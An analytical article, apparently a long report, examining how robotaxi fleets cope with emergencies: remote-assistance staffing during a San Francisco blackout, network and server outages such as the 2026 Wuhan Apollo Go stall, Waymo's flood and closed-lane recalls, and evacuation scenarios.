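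Whoever is right, a tenth of a second made no practical difference on December 20, when cars waited minutes for a person to become free. Markey had also asked for the average and worst-case times between a car's request and a person's response. Less than two months after the blackout, Waymo answered that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gave no worst case.

Some of the replies describe what happens when help runs short. Waymo said that if one of its four centres has an outage, the others automatically take over its work. That protects against a loss of staff but doesn't add staff during a surge. Zoox said it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time, and will offer fewer robotaxis, call in more people or move work to another centre if necessary. Aurora (2026) said that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the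 freeway.

On the day his office published its findings, Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance. In his letter, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and connection delay, and require companies to report more, but the listed measures did not include a minimum staffing level. For emergencies, the reporting requirement might be the most useful measure if it included the number of requests and the longest waits.

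### Whether 70 people could have run out

The public figures don't obviously explain the backlog that Waymo described. If nearly all of its 7,000 crossings of dark signals happened in the six hours before it suspended service, its cars made about 20 crossings a minute. Even if every crossing led to a request for help, a staff of 70 would fall behind only if each request took more than 3.5 minutes (70 / 20).

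In its blog post, Waymo says that its cars "may occasionally" ask for confirmation at a dark signal. If one crossing in five led to a request and each took 30 seconds, two people could have handled them all. Something must have made the load much heavier than these averages suggest, and there are several candidates:

- The crossings may have come in a peak. Waymo told the utilities commission that requests surged only at about 5 p.m., so an average over six hours hides the worst of it.
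- The 70 people also had to serve every other city, where Saturday evening is presumably busy too. (The figure itself dates from February, so the number in December may have been different.)
- Not all 70 could necessarily answer. Waymo told Markey that its system matches each request with an agent certified for that type of task.
- Weak mobile data may have delayed the video from the cars, so that each request took longer.
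- The 7,000 covers only completed crossings. A car may have sent several requests at one signal, or asked for help with the surrounding gridlock.

Two of these together would be enough to occupy all the available staff. Suppose half of the crossings came in the last hour and only a third of the staff were free to help San Francisco. That makes 58 crossings a minute for 23 people, who would all be busy if each crossing took an average of 24 seconds of their time. If only one crossing in five led to a request, each request would have to take about two minutes to keep them all busy. Half the crossings in one hour is a rather extreme assumption, but two minutes per request seems plausible at a dark intersection full of confused drivers.

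The disclosed data don't show which explanation is right. That would require the number of requests in each minute after 5 p.m., how long each took, and how many certified agents were logged in. Waymo probably has these figures, because it told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

If shared staff were part of the cause, a blackout in San Francisco could also leave a car waiting in Phoenix. Waymo did not mention this effect in either of its accounts of the day. The staff now have more cities to cover. Waymo had expanded to 3,500 vehicles in 11 cities by June 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

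### How many cars one person can support

Researchers have not settled on how many cars one remote worker can handle. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways for remote staff to guide cars past road works, including a design in which one person handles requests from several cars at once and can watch a second car's front camera on an extra display. It leaves the maximum number of cars open, partly because switching between them takes time. Someone who switches from one intersection to another has to work out again where the traffic is coming from. In the queue model, this switching time adds to s.

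*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) assigns each remote operator only one car at a time and has a separate fleet manager watch for problems across many cars. It cites earlier work arguing that one person can't do both jobs, because each requires a detailed understanding of a different situation. In a blackout, the company running the fleet needs people to release individual cars and, at the same time, someone to notice that hundreds of them have the same problem.

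The ratios of cars to remote workers that companies and analysts quote are hard to compare. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. Goldman Sachs estimates that the industry now has six cars per remote worker and will have 26 by 2035, according to Wong in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Waymo's figure of 43 is higher than that forecast, but it counts only people on duty. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so 43 cars per person on duty is equivalent to roughly ten per employee.

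Human Progress takes the 70 agents as evidence that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of driving by themselves. That is a fair conclusion about normal days, but we can learn very little from the ratio of cars to agents about a day when many cars need help at once. The invented example had only 15 cars per agent, yet a third of the fleet stood still when each request took two minutes instead of one.

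A hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 put a similar strain on staff at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, with an apparently better result. According to Wong, the cars pulled over by themselves, and a remote worker then spent several "tense and incredibly busy" hours checking that each had stopped safely and phoning the passengers. Wong relies on interviews with Pony.ai's staff and doesn't say how many cars were involved or how long anyone waited. Still, a car that has already pulled over can wait for a person without blocking the road, unlike one that needs permission to leave an intersection.

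### Ways to shorten the queue

The obvious remedy is more staff. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Mahmood asked for this at the March hearing, saying Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". In the invented example, ten more people would cut each stop from ten minutes to four and the number of stationary cars from 200 to 100. Another ten would nearly eliminate the queue.

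On most days those 20 people would have nothing to do, but an operator can't wait for a blackout to hire them because training takes months. Motional trains its remote agents for about 60 days, and new staff at Pony.ai typically spend about six months under one-on-one supervision after their initial month of training. A company could train other employees in advance and call them in, but people who rarely do the job are more likely to approve something they shouldn't. Even an agent on regular duty wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it could pass a school bus. Waymo has over 100 specialists on call for major incidents, though it hasn't said whether any of them can answer cars' requests.

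Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less and less often per mile, and that staffing levels "will change accordingly". If it cuts staff in line with this average rate, it will have fewer people to help the next time many cars ask at once.

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper and works faster. Marking an outage region reduces requests about dark signals, but a car may then cross an intersection where a person would have told it to wait. Engineers can reduce requests this way only for problems they have anticipated. Reducing one type of request also may not reduce the total. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but these shares don't show how many interactions remained.

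An operator can reduce questions of every type by taking cars off the road, as Zoox says it would. With 300 cars in the example instead of 600, the work would occupy 30 people and the queue would disappear. But the operator has to remove the cars before its staff are all busy.

Another option is to answer requests from the most disruptive cars first. Suppose one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or a whole street. If staff take those requests first, the blocking cars barely wait, and the others wait about nine minutes instead of eight. That extra minute is well worth it if the software can tell which cars are in the way. A car may detect a siren behind it, but it can't easily determine that a fire engine three blocks away needs the street. Prioritizing requests also helps little if most of the stopped cars are blocking intersections.

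Finally, the software could set a time limit, after which the car stops waiting and decides alone. In the example, a two-minute limit would reduce the number of stationary cars from 200 to about 90, and the software would resolve about a fifth of the questions without a person. The danger is that the software was unsure in each of those cases and would be deciding with no more information than it had before the wait.

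A car that gets no answer in time could pull over instead of crossing, however. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff can drive on to find an appropriate place to pull over. On December 20, many cars presumably still had a connection but nobody was free to answer them, so they stayed where they were. If cars treated a long wait for an answer like a lost connection, some of them would get out of the road. But a car in the middle of an intersection may not be able to pull over without finishing the crossing it was waiting for permission to make.

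## Loss of mobile networks or of the operator's central system

A robotaxi can also lose its remote help if the mobile connection or the operator's own computers fail. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Five months later, their operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, had still not said why.

### What a car needs from outside

The car carries its map and the computers that detect a cyclist and apply the brakes, because an answer from a distant server might come too late or not at all. It uses the mobile network to receive dispatch messages, which specify whom to pick up and where, and map updates, which show closed roads and new road works. In health checks, the car reports its position, battery level and faults over the network, and the operator's system can order it back to the depot. Remote assistance needs the most network capacity, because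 the car has to send live video.

A car can operate without dispatch, map updates and remote assistance for different lengths of time. Without dispatch, it can finish its current trip. Without map updates, it can drive for hours on an ordinary day, though its map won't show a street that the city closed ten minutes ago. Without remote assistance, it can drive until it meets a situation it can't handle alone. At Waymo's California rate of about one remote assistance stop every 200 miles, about one car in 40 would need help on a five-mile trip.

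A car doesn't have to stop as soon as it loses its connection. But operators have good reasons not to let it drive on indefinitely, since nobody could send it a warning about a fire ahead or talk to a passenger who had fallen ill.

### Three ways to lose contact

The car and the server usually exchange a short signal, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals. If the car receives none for a set time, it treats the connection as lost. A limit of two seconds might make the car stop in every underpass, but with a limit of five minutes it could drive two miles at city speed while nobody could reach it.

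Waymo's cars can pull over by themselves after losing contact, but it is less clear what they do when the connection works and a request for remote help goes unanswered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith repeats that he does not know what the system does while it waits for that help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would class it as Level 4, SAE's grade for systems that need no human to take over within the conditions they are designed for. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition, which might rule out some of the places where a car can now stop and still meet the definition.

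Congestion is harder for a car to detect than a lost connection. The heartbeat message that confirms the connection is only a few bytes long, so it may get through a crowded network that delays video by many seconds. The car then registers a working connection and waits, while the remote worker looks at a frozen picture. Mobile networks also give most of their capacity to downloads, but a car that needs remote help mainly uploads data.

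When the operator's server fails, a car may stop receiving messages, just as it would if the network failed. But a server failure affects every car that relies on that server, including those with a perfect signal. A server can also malfunction while still sending messages. For example, a faulty health check could cause it to order working cars to stop.

### North Beach, August 2023

In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood of narrow streets, in the best-known stall that an operator blamed on network congestion. Tandon and colleagues describe the cars standing close together in the travel lanes, unable to clear the road. Cruise said that crowds at Outside Lands, a music festival in Golden Gate Park, had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars.

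The festival was about five miles from North Beach. A mobile mast in a city serves only the streets around it, so the crowd shouldn't have overloaded the masts in North Beach. It could have overloaded network equipment that many masts share, but that is hard to judge without measurements from the carrier.

The cars may also have made the congestion worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car that requests help sends video at 4 megabits a second and the local mast can receive 40. Ten such cars on the same few blocks would use all of that capacity, even if nobody else were using the network.

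Critics of Cruise had a stronger objection than the distance, namely that if a concert could cut the company off from its cars, an earthquake could too, because so many people would use their phones at once. If Cruise's explanation was true, the problem was more worrying than a software bug that the company could have fixed quickly. The explanation also left open why the cars didn't pull over when help failed to arrive. Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars do this.

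### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls at around 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars stuck on the roads, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars with flashing hazard lights on major roads and elevated highways, and other drivers steering round them. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to deal with the cars.

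A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that he told Wang Zhen a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. Apollo Go offered him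 a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (a little under three dollars) each.

Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One waited ten minutes in a stopped car with a message on the screen promising staff within five, then pressed the button and reached an employee in well under a minute. The employee blamed a network fault and let the passenger leave, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger said that the system cut off every emergency call and that reaching customer service by phone took more than 20 attempts, the news site iFeng reported in August. Apollo Go seems to have had too few people answering its phones, as Waymo did in December.

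Police said nobody was injured. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports that there were no accidents either, which seems inconsistent with the videos. Wang Zhen describes footage of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) mentions a clip that appeared to show a collision on a highway. There were very probably some collisions, but no official count has appeared.

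The cars probably made a programmed stop, which left them in the middle of the road. The Next Web writes that they activated no emergency protocol, but the blinking hazard lights it describes and the message on the passenger's screen suggest that they did.

### What is known about the cause

Based on a preliminary investigation, the police called the cause a "system failure". On April 2, Wuhan's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its conclusions, according to FintecDaily. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by late July. In early September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not explained the cause or the repairs it had made.

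Many accounts blame the cloud, meaning Baidu's central servers or the cars' link to them, but this is unconfirmed. An iFeng article published 100 days after the stall, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered their minimal-risk strategy. FintecDaily refers to a "large-scale cloud failure" but says in the same sentence that Baidu has not revealed the cause. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats the stall as evidence that central cloud systems make whole fleets vulnerable.

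A communication failure is still a reasonable guess. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang Zhen that so many simultaneous stops suggested a breakdown in communication with the backend system more than a fault in the driving software. Apollo Go gave two passengers the same explanation. Lu's car could also drive off the carriageway once the emergency system had responded, so its sensors and brakes presumably worked.

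But a faulty software update could also stop many cars at once, and a message on one car's screen listed an abnormality in the "driving system" as the cause. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes analysts who considered a cloud communication problem or a weakness in the algorithms possible causes. An industry source told The Paper that the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, but that doesn't explain what the check had found.

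The fault may have affected only part of Apollo Go's fleet. The Next Web describes a type of failure in which every vehicle fails in the same way at the same time. But it also says Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and only about 100 were reported to have stopped. The officer's figure was a minimum, and some cars were no doubt parked or charging. If that does not explain the difference, the fault must have been limited to some of the cars, such as those on one server, one mobile carrier or one software version. Baidu could determine which from its logs.

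Baidu has continued to advertise its safety. In August it claimed an "outstanding safety record", with one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres (Baidu, 2026). In November its founder, Robin Li, said this record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The airbag figure may well be accurate, but 100 cars stopped on a ring road for two hours would hardly affect it.

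### China's halt on new permits

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. According to EFE, companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. The halt also covered Baidu's competitors, although none of their cars had stalled in Wuhan.

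Regulators have since lifted the halt on permits, at least in part, without telling the public what had gone wrong. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in July that an industry-wide review had finished in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

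Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on April 1. Its customer service told Wang Zhen that operations had resumed, but later reports contradict this. From early July, residents filmed its cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. In August, passengers could order rides in three outlying districts, but FintecDaily reports that people in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

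### Four ways to limit the damage

The most useful protection is a car that can leave the road without help. This works whether the network is down or crowded or the server has failed, provided the car also responds when a connection that seems to work has carried no messages for a long time. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. An elevated ring road may have no shoulder, in which case the car has to drive to the next exit. At 60 kilometres an hour, an exit two kilometres ahead is two minutes away, and a car should not drive that long if its driving software has failed. The car therefore has to distinguish a fault in its own system, when it should stop, from a loss of outside contact, when it should drive on to the exit.

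China may soon require this ability. According to the iFeng article, the draft of a national standard, completed in June, required the driving system to cope on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The government published the final standard, GB 44721-2026, in August, and Xinhua reports that it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk strategy, and that a Baidu subsidiary helped draft it. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions lost connections, so that requirement may have changed.

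A second mobile carrier helps if one company's network goes down. It helps much less in a blackout or a crowd, which is likely to disrupt both networks, and not at all if the operator's server has failed.

In a staged release, the operator sends new software to a few cars first. If 1 percent of a fleet of 1,000 gets a faulty update, ten cars stop instead of 1,000. This works only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. An error that occurs only under heavy load, or only when the connection drops, could go unnoticed through every stage.

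Separate regional servers keep a failure in one city from stopping cars in another. They would not have helped in Wuhan if one server handled the whole city. To limit a failure within a city, the operator has to assign neighbouring cars to different servers. This costs more and makes dispatch harder to coordinate, but the cars that still worked would not add to the blockage.

There is little public evidence that operators use these protections. The evidence is strongest for pulling over, which Waymo says its cars can do and Pony.ai's cars reportedly did in the Beijing hailstorm. Waymo's remote assistance centres back one another up, but that doesn't show how the company arranges its servers. Software companies commonly release updates in stages, and suppliers of remote driving equipment often combine several mobile networks. Robotaxi companies probably do some of both, but they rarely say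 how many cars receive an update first or what happens when a mobile network fails.

A lost connection is much easier to rehearse than a blackout or an earthquake. On a quiet night, with staff nearby, an operator could cut the link to 20 cars and record where each one stopped, and a regulator could ask to observe.

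## Floods, storms and closed roads

A flood or road closure can cause problems for a robotaxi even when its sensors, software and connection all work, because the street has changed. In 2026 Waymo issued one recall after a car drove into floodwater and two after cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

### When the road no longer matches the map

A detailed map is most useful when the sensors work poorly. If rain hides the lane markings, the software can still work out the car's lane by matching kerbs and buildings against the map. But when a crew closes a lane overnight, the map still shows it as open, and the software has to choose between the map and the sensors. If it relies too much on the map, the car drives into the closed lane, but if it drops the map whenever the sensors detect something unexpected, the car may brake for cones stacked on the back of a truck.

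The cones that mark a closed lane can be far apart. Federal guidelines in the United States allow gaps of up to 130 feet (40 metres) where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour. Human drivers see the cones as a line, but software that looks for free space identifies the gaps between them as free space.

Water is even harder because it hides the road surface. Smooth water acts like a mirror at a shallow angle. For a lidar sensor two metres above the road, about two-thirds of the light that hits the water 30 metres ahead reflects forward, away from the car. The rest enters the water, where mud scatters it. The sensor may register a gap in the road, or a false, upside-down copy of whatever stands behind the water. A camera mostly records a reflection of the sky.

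A few centimetres of depth can make the difference between a splash and a lost car. Water pushes a car up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, so the lift in kilograms is roughly

lift = 1,000 × A × (d − c)

where *A* is the area of the car's underside in square metres, *d* the depth and *c* the ground clearance, both in metres. With an area of 8 square metres and a clearance of 17 centimetres, water 30 centimetres deep lifts about 1,040 kilograms. A two-tonne car has then lost half its weight on the road, and with it about half its grip. The National Weather Service accordingly warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars.

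A good map could help an autonomous vehicle measure the depth of floodwater. The surface of still water is level, so if the map records the height of the road, the software can find the road's height at the water's edge and subtract the height of its lowest point. If the edge is 25 centimetres above the bottom of a dip, the water at the bottom is 25 centimetres deep. This method fails if the flood has washed away the road, and it doesn't measure how fast the water is moving.

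Training data may also mislead the software. Nearly all the water in recorded city driving is shallow, and cars drove through it without harm. A network trained on those recordings will learn to slow down and carry on, which is right for almost every puddle but may be wrong for a flooded road.

### Slow, stop, turn round or reroute

Once the software has detected water or a closure, it has to judge whether the car can get through and then choose what to do. The judgement can be very one-sided. If *p* is the chance that the water is too deep, *L* the loss if the car drives in and *D* the cost of a detour, it should turn away when

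p × L > D

Suppose deep water would destroy an empty car worth $150,000, and a detour costs $5. The car should then turn away if the chance of deep water is greater than 1 in 30,000. With a passenger aboard, the limit is far stricter. On a wet day there are puddles on every street, so the car can't keep running in the rain if it avoids all water. It has to be almost certain that the puddles it drives through are shallow.

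Slowing down gives the software more time and a better view of the water. At 10 metres, smooth water reflects less than a third of the lidar's light away from the sensor, compared with two-thirds at 30 metres. The closer view helps only if the car can still stop before the water's edge. On a wet road, a car needs about 40 metres to brake from 40 miles an hour and about 16 metres from 25 miles an hour.

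Stopping in a bad place can also cause problems. During a storm in Austin in 2024, self-driving cars pulled over because of the weather and partly blocked traffic lanes and a ramp. Stopping was the right response if their sensors no longer worked well enough in the rain, but a ramp often has only one lane, so one badly parked car can close it. A storm also affects every car in the area at about the same time, so the best places to pull over fill up.

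Turning round is often the best choice on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a fast divided road and impossible on a freeway. A car can avoid the closure by rerouting if it is notified before the last junction. Fleets have an advantage over individual drivers here, because the first car to detect a flooded street can send the location to all the others within seconds.

### The San Antonio flood

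On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away, but no one was injured, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that carmakers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. The company wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The failure was therefore in how the software responded after it detected the flooding.

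The reason the car kept going is not public, because Waymo left the cause section of the form blank. The software may have underestimated the water's depth. It may have been able to respond to water only by slowing down, or it may have weighed the risk of going on against the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped. Waymo described the defect as occurring only on faster roads, which fits the last explanation slightly better, but this is a guess.

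The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could drive without a human and used the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. None had to visit a workshop. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the fleet's operational design domain, ruling out more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded fast road. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* quotes a company statement that described this as limiting access to faster roads where flash flooding might occur.

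Waymo called these restrictions "additional", so it probably already had some weather limits, and those limits had not kept this car away from the water. The new restrictions also did not improve how the car responds to a flooded road. If a car still reached a flooded high-speed road, presumably because the rain was heavier or more local than forecast, it could make the same mistake.

Electrek (2026) reported that an over-the-air software update would resolve the entire recall, but in May Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo had to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy since.

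About a month after the flood, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The new limits, which kept cars off certain roads, may have failed, or the cars may have driven into water on slower streets that the limits did not cover.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

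Roadworks should be easier to handle than floods, because road agencies plan most freeway closures in advance. But Waymo's cars drove into freeway closures 13 times in just over five weeks in the spring of 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The first six were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

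The total of 13 is a minimum, since Waymo wrote that it had also considered "other events". It gave two causes for the May entries, joined by "and/or", so it isn't clear how many cars each one affected. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo did not name these hazards, but they could include a slow truck or debris in the open lane. A car avoiding such a hazard would tend to move into the closed lane, which is empty up to the point where the workers and machines are.

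This recall covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system, all able to use freeways without a driver. Unlike the flood recall, it came with a software remedy. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures and to allow more remote assistance for a car that had already entered one.

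Slowing down is important partly because it gives remote staff time to help. On KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said the connection delay is a big problem at 70 miles an hour. He is right that remote help is much less useful at that speed, but the connection probably adds less delay than the time a person needs to understand the scene. At that speed, a car covers about five metres in 150 milliseconds, the typical delay Waymo gives for its US centres. If a person then needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car travels more than 150 metres further and is well past the first cones.

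Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and finished on June 29. It started returning to freeways on June 25, presumably with the cars that already had the new software.

### California's freeway ban of November 2026

The cars continued to enter closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the company's next recall documents, reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The update was not enough to prevent these incidents, but it may still have helped, because the fleet had grown since the spring and Waymo may have counted incidents differently each time.

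On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles modified Waymo's deployment permit to bar both passenger rides and driverless testing on the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department made the change public on November 17 and called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It cited the entry on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5 and the traffic break a day later.

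The department told CBS News that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. That is probably why the department imposed the ban itself instead of leaving the decision to Waymo, which had already taken its cars off freeways in the spring. The ban has no end date and depends on the department's review of Waymo's corrections.

Waymo itself halted freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in California. It still runs its service on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

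On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers reports cover 4,488 vehicles each, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who then briefly disappeared from its view. Hawkins told KJZZ four days later that Waymo had already sent out software to address the problems behind the ban. That seems true only of the hand signals, for which Waymo had finished an update on November 6. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. On November 30 it still had no remedy, and its only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

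### Withdrawing the cars or improving their judgement

An operator can protect people from these mistakes by withdrawing cars when it expects trouble, or by improving the cars' software so they can handle it. Withdrawal works at once, even before anyone knows what caused a mistake. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within hours of the San Antonio flood, too soon to have written and tested new driving software.

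When Waymo paused service in the Bay Area before the Thanksgiving storms, its passengers there had to find another way to travel or stay at home. The area accounts for an estimated 29,000 Waymo rides a day, based on Hubbard's and Bloomberg's figures for September and assuming that rides are spread in the same proportion as cars. Most passengers could call a taxi with a driver, though probably with a longer wait and at a higher price, because more people want taxis in the rain. Losing the service is harder on a blind person who uses robotaxis to travel alone than on someone who could drive their own car instead.

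Repeated withdrawals also make a service hard to rely on for regular trips, such as a commute or a weekly hospital appointment. San Antonio had no Waymo service for part of May because of the April flood. Electrek expected it to return, and soon afterwards the company suspended it again because of the weather.

Weather forecasts are a rather imprecise way to decide when to withdraw autonomous vehicles. A flash flood may fill one underpass and leave the rest of the city dry, so pausing the whole service cancels thousands of rides to keep cars off a few streets. A storm can also form after the cars have set out, so they have to drive back to the depot in it.

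Closing only some roads disrupts travel less, but riders are still affected. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that trips in California may become longer and more expensive without freeways. A 13-mile trip, about the distance from downtown San Francisco to the airport, takes 14 minutes at 55 miles an hour and 31 minutes at 25. The spring halt fell on a holiday weekend, when many people were making that trip.

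Better driving software would avoid most of these problems, but passengers and road workers are at risk until it is good enough. Waymo sent its cars back onto freeways in June with software it believed was better, and by November they had entered at least 11 more closed lanes. No one was injured, but that was at least partly luck, because construction zones have workers in them on some nights and not on others.

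The two policies work best together. An operator can keep passengers off flooded or closed roads while specialists drive the cars there and record sensor data, as Waymo is doing on freeways. The operator can then reopen roads one type at a time, starting with slow streets where a car can stop within a few metres. This is slower than sending out an update and resuming the service nine days later. But Waymo still had no finished remedy for floods after seven months, so it had good reason to stay off fast roads when heavy rain was forecast.

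### How human drivers compare

Human drivers are also bad at judging the depth of floodwater, largely because they can't see the bottom either. The National Weather Service attributes more than half of flood drownings in the United States to people driving into dangerous floodwater. These drivers are often in a hurry or following somebody who got through, and many drive past a barrier.

Flood deaths are too rare to show whether robotaxis handle floods better than human drivers do. Floods kill very roughly 100 people a year in the United States. If half of them die in vehicles, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, that is one death for every 64 billion miles. At the rate Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, its cars would need more than 400 years to cover that distance. Cars enter floodwater and come out far more often than people die in it, but nobody counts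 how often human drivers do this. Waymo, by contrast, has to report a defect to a federal agency after a single empty car floats away.

The National Weather Service teaches drivers to "Turn around, don't drown". Many people know the rule but ignore it when they are late for work. A robotaxi isn't under that pressure, so it could follow the rule more consistently, but its software must first distinguish a flood from a puddle. In San Antonio, the car didn't turn around, even though it had detected the danger and had no passenger to deliver.

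## Evacuations, wildfires and earthquakes

An operator can pause its robotaxi service before a forecast storm, but nobody can forecast an earthquake. California's early-warning system gives a few tens of seconds at best. In ten seconds, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 110 metres, which is enough to leave an intersection or a short overpass but not to reach a depot. The fleet would still be on the streets when traffic signals lost power, the mobile network became congested and debris fell on the road.

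After the December blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block responders in an earthquake, flood or fire. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reported similar fears about evacuations. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman, who expected "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road" after an earthquake. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time, so his number was too high for that city. These are all projections, and there seems to be no documented case of a robotaxi fleet in a destructive earthquake or a mass evacuation.

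### The few real cases

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, two months after Waymo opened its service in the city to the public. No public account seems to describe what the company's cars did during the fires.

Human drivers blocked roads in those fires. In Pacific Palisades, people stuck in traffic on Sunset Boulevard left their cars and fled on foot, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside to let fire engines through. Those drivers got out because the road was already jammed and the fire was close. A robotaxi might stop for some other reason while traffic is still moving, and cause the jam.

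A tsunami warning covered San Francisco's coast for about an hour on December 5, 2024, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in the city. The company does not appear to have published anything about how its cars responded.

The closest recorded case to an evacuation is the August 2025 grass fire on Interstate 280, when officers led traffic the wrong way back to an exit and one officer had to take over a Waymo. Sending traffic the wrong way is standard practice in large evacuations. Before a hurricane, some southern states reverse a freeway's inbound lanes so that every lane leads away from the coast, which is called *contraflow*. A robotaxi's map would still show the reversed lanes running toward the coast. One Waymo's trouble on Interstate 280 is weak evidence, but a hurricane evacuation could require every car on the road to drive the wrong way.

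### Jobs that get in each other's way

In a disaster, a fleet has to leave the danger area, keep evacuation and emergency routes clear, and get its passengers somewhere safe. The city may also want it to evacuate other people.

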